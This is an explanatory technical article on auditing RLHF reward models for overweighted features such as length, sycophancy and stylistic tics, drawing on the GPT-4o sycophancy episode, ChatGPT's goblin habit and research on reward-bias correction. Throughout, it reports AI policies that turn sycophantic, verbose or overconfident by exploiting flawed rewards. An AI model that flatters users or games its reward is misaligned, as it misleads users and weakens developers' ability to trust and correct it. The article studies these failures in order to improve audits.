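The oldest worry about overweighted features is that RLHF mainly makes responses longer, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of it. Lamparth and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that learned rewards correlate with length and that trained policies become verbose. The finding is dated, since most newer reward models in the length tests penalised padding. But it is still worth asking what share of a training gain comes from length, and the question has more than one answer.

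In the example, training raises the average score by $1.15 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 1.39$ points. Length contributes 0.24 of these directly, or 17 per cent. An auditor could instead compare responses of the same length before and after training. At any given length, the trained policy's responses score 0.75 points higher than the starting policy's. The other 0.64 points, or 46 per cent of the gain, accompany the shift towards longer responses.

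The second figure is larger because it includes the extra quality that longer responses tend to have. So a report that half of a gain "was length" does not mean half was padding. In this example, quality rose by more than a standard deviation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

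Invented numbers show how this can happen without any change to the primary reward model. Suppose it has a weight of −0.5 on flattery, the thumbs signal has a weight of +1, and the thumbs signal makes up a share $m$ of the combined reward. The combined weight on flattery is then

$$-0.5(1-m) + m = -0.5 + 1.5m.$$

With a share of 20 per cent, the weight is −0.2 and training still discourages flattery, but at 40 per cent the weight is +0.1 and training encourages flattery. An auditor who tested only the primary reward model would find −0.5 in both cases. To catch the reversal, the auditor would have to score flattering and neutral versions of the same responses with the combined reward that training would use.

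The audit would also have needed the right reference judgement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that testers were told to focus on tone and style, but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, and the company launched it. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI describing its informal "vibe checks" as a way to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. By that standard the checks partly worked, but the company gave more weight to the A/B results.

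An auditor who used those A/B results as the reference might have judged a reward for flattery to be well calibrated, because the reward and the results both measured users' immediate approval. Under OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy, any positive weight on flattery would have counted as an overweight.

### ChatGPT's goblins

With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins and gremlins more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find the habit especially alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

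Most of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of ChatGPT's optional styles. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher, with a positive difference in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. An auditor could have made this kind of comparison before training, with no new data except sampled responses.

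The comparison doesn't isolate the word, however. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the designers wanted this reward to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again would show how much the word itself affected the score. The 76.2 per cent is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was.

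It is less clear whether an earlier audit would have tested the word. Few people would list goblins as a feature, and a search of sampled responses might have found too few mentions to notice. A more practical check would be to compare word frequencies in the policy's responses at several points during training, then test how the words whose use grew fastest affect the reward.

Even a perfect audit of the Nerdy reward would have missed some of the effects of training. OpenAI applied this reward only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. The formula for the ideal end point can't explain this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learnt on one can appear on others.

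Reusing the model's responses as training data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded responses contain the tic, the policy produces it more often, and some of these responses become fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words.

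OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

### Correcting the reward model

After an audit finds an overweight, the obvious next step is to retrain the reward model on examples in which the response with the feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither response had the feature, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the chosen response to the edited one, mixing in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to limit side effects.

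This roughly halved the average gap between the models' skew and people's, and cut average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose for the other two features, from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, which fits how they built the new pairs. The response with the feature is always the worse one, so retraining lowers the feature's weight whatever it was before. Before retraining, the reward models favoured structure about as much as people did, and favoured agreement slightly less than people did. An auditor could avoid overcorrection by building such pairs only for features the audit found to be overweighted.

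Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, includes some training pairs that differ mainly in a feature that should not matter, and labels them as ties. A tie label pulls the two scores together, so it moves the feature's weight towards zero instead of below it. This suits features whose intended weight is zero, but zero would be the wrong target for padding if the designers share people's mild dislike of it.

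Other corrections avoid retraining. Null-space projection removes the same direction from every response. *BIASREDUCER*, by Liu and colleagues, instead chooses which edits to make to the reward head for each new dataset. It ranks attributes by how strongly the score varies with each one and how much the corresponding edit would change the scores. The ranking needs no preference labels for the new dataset, but neither measure can distinguish a weight that is too high from one the designers intended. The method therefore relies on a fixed list of suspect attributes and a limit on how much each edit may reduce accuracy on a validation set.

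The edits raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged over five reward models. Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with the original and the edited RM-Mistral. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

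| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward lengthened Qwen's responses by 57 words, while training on the edited reward lengthened them by only 11 and produced higher quality. For Llama, the edit reduced verbosity and sycophancy at about the same quality. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because they come from what the policies wrote. But RM-Mistral was the most style-driven of the five reward models on the Chatbot Arena test, so it had the most to gain from the edit. The table also doesn't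 measure how confident the policies sounded or how often they were factually right, and correcting for length can affect both.

### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction for one overweighted feature moves the policy towards another. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty on length:

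$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\, n_{\text{tok}}(y)/100,$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response. They used penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, and 600 training steps.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
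| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended. But the policy also became more confident, its confidence became less informative, and it lost 15 percentage points of accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it answered in its own words. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so RLHF by itself was not the cause.

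One likely mechanism is that hedges add length. At $\lambda = 8$, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so training for brevity favors dropping it. The Skywork model already tends to score hedged answers lower, which further favors dropping hedges.

It is less clear why accuracy fell. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems unlikely to have made the policy less accurate on its own. The policy may do worse on factual questions when it has fewer words to work out an answer. Asking the penalised policy for longer answers to the same questions would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, the short answers probably caused the drop. In Lamparth and colleagues' classification, a correction counts as harmful substitution if another unwanted feature moves and true reward falls, whether or not the first caused the second.

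The penalty was also large. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting a response from 204 to 170 tokens raises its reward by 2.7 points, more than the 2.30 the same reward model adds for a list on how-to prompts. The coefficient was a fixed number, not an estimate of how much the Skywork model overweights length, and this model already penalised padding in the maths tests. So the experiment shows that a strong length penalty can do damage elsewhere, but it doesn't show that removing a measured overweight of ordinary size would do the same.

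Correlations in a policy's responses partly indicate what else a correction may change. In the Gaussian case, removing a weight $a$ on length changes the average of feature $j$ by $-a\,\Sigma_{1j}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{1j}$ is its covariance with length. Features that are more common in short responses will therefore increase. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a correlation in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

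A length penalty could therefore encourage this kind of flattery. No such effect appeared in the GRPO experiment, but that experiment measured a different behavior, how often the policy changed its answer under pressure from the user. The researchers also found no reliable link with length when they asked the models only for a verdict on each post. A correlation from one set of prompts is a reason to check for a side effect, but it is weak evidence that the side effect will occur.

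### Why an audit score cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of the corrected reward model on the same responses, however thorough, is always enough to rule out substitution. Their theorem covers every measure that depends only on the original score, the corrected score, the features and the true reward on the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy, win rates, linear reliance and any combination of them. The result holds even if the auditor knows the true reward, which no real auditor does.

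The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one audit distribution, but four starting policies. True reward is quality, and the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length. With $\beta = 1$ and covariances chosen here for illustration, the drift formula gives four outcomes:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
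|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is the same in all four rows because nothing the audit measures has changed. The outcomes differ because the longer responses are better in some starting policies and worse or less confident in others.

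The theorem is an existence result, so it doesn't show how often real audits fail to distinguish these outcomes. It relies on invented policies with a single prompt, normally distributed features and a linear score. It also requires audit responses that don't come from the starting policy. Public benchmarks normally meet this condition because they use the same responses whatever policy a developer plans to train, but an auditor can avoid it by sampling responses from the starting policy.

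There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. They also found that the length correction by Huang and colleagues left all four newer reward models with a negative correlation between length and score among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, but left all five reward models with a positive correlation on grade-school maths. For one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of best-of-n selection on the maths problems by 3.6 points.

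The choice of audit responses can determine whether a correction raises or lowers true reward, even with the same reward model and starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the score depends on length and on the square of length, so the fitted weight depends on how long the audited responses are. If their average standardised length is 0, the weight is 1.00, and subtracting it lowers true reward by 0.10. If the average is −1.5, the weight is −1.40, and subtracting it raises true reward by 0.14.

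A correction can also change the spread of the scores, which affects how far training moves the policy. Removing a feature can increase the spread. In another of their examples, subtracting a weight of 0.5 on one feature raises the standard deviation of the score from 1.12 to 1.41, because that feature had partly cancelled the others. With the same $\beta$, the policy then moves further from the starting model than it would without the correction.

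To tell the outcomes apart, an auditor has to compare the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues' second theorem proves that it is then enough to measure the change in true reward and the change in the average value of each other feature that should not matter. They define the outcomes by these same quantities, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

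Both measurements are difficult. Nobody has the true reward for open-ended questions, so an auditor needs a substitute such as factual accuracy or human votes. The auditor can also rule out substitution only among the features on their list. Averages can hide changes, for example when half of the responses become more confident and the other half less so. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using best-of-n selection or a short training run, with two or more starting policies from different model families.

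Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported all of this evidence. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. One of the two is the null-space correction by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, which still helped on four of five reward models. Another 12 works reported that the policy improved but did not measure a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

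Many of the 12 corrections may have succeeded even though the evidence is missing. Lamparth and colleagues proposed the standard after most of the works had appeared.

### If the audit corrects nothing

The theorem doesn't undermine an audit that only measures weights. If a reward model adds 2.30 points for a list on a certain set of prompts, that remains true whatever happens in training. But a prediction that the policy will therefore write more lists depends on the starting policy, which the audit may never have sampled.

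An auditor who knows which policy the developers will train can sample its responses, measure the features on them, and use $\Sigma g/\beta$ as a rough forecast of how far training will move each feature's average. This can change which overweights look urgent. With $\beta = 1$ and uncorrelated features, a weight of 0.3 on a feature with a standard deviation of 1 moves that feature's average by 0.3, while a weight of 2 on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves that feature's average by only 0.02.

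The auditor can use the same samples to forecast the effect of training without assuming normal distributions or a linear score. The auditor weights the responses to each prompt in proportion to $\exp(R/\beta)$, then recalculates the average of every feature. This works well only while training is mild. In the quality and length example, 10,000 weighted responses give about as precise an estimate as 2,500 unweighted ones at $\beta = 1$, but only about 38 at $\beta = 0.5$, because a few high-scoring responses get most of the weight. For stronger training, best-of-n selection or a short training run gives a better forecast.

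The auditor should also report how the features correlate in the policy's responses, even if nobody has asked for a correction. A developer who learns that a reward model overweights length may well add a length penalty, and would need to know whether the policy's short responses are also its most confident.

None of these forecasts would have covered everything that happened with the goblins. They apply only to features the auditor measures and to prompts on which the reward is used. OpenAI's creature words were an unlisted feature, and they spread to prompts without that reward. To find such a change, an auditor has to compare the policy's responses before and after training, on both ordinary and rewarded prompts, without a fixed list of features.
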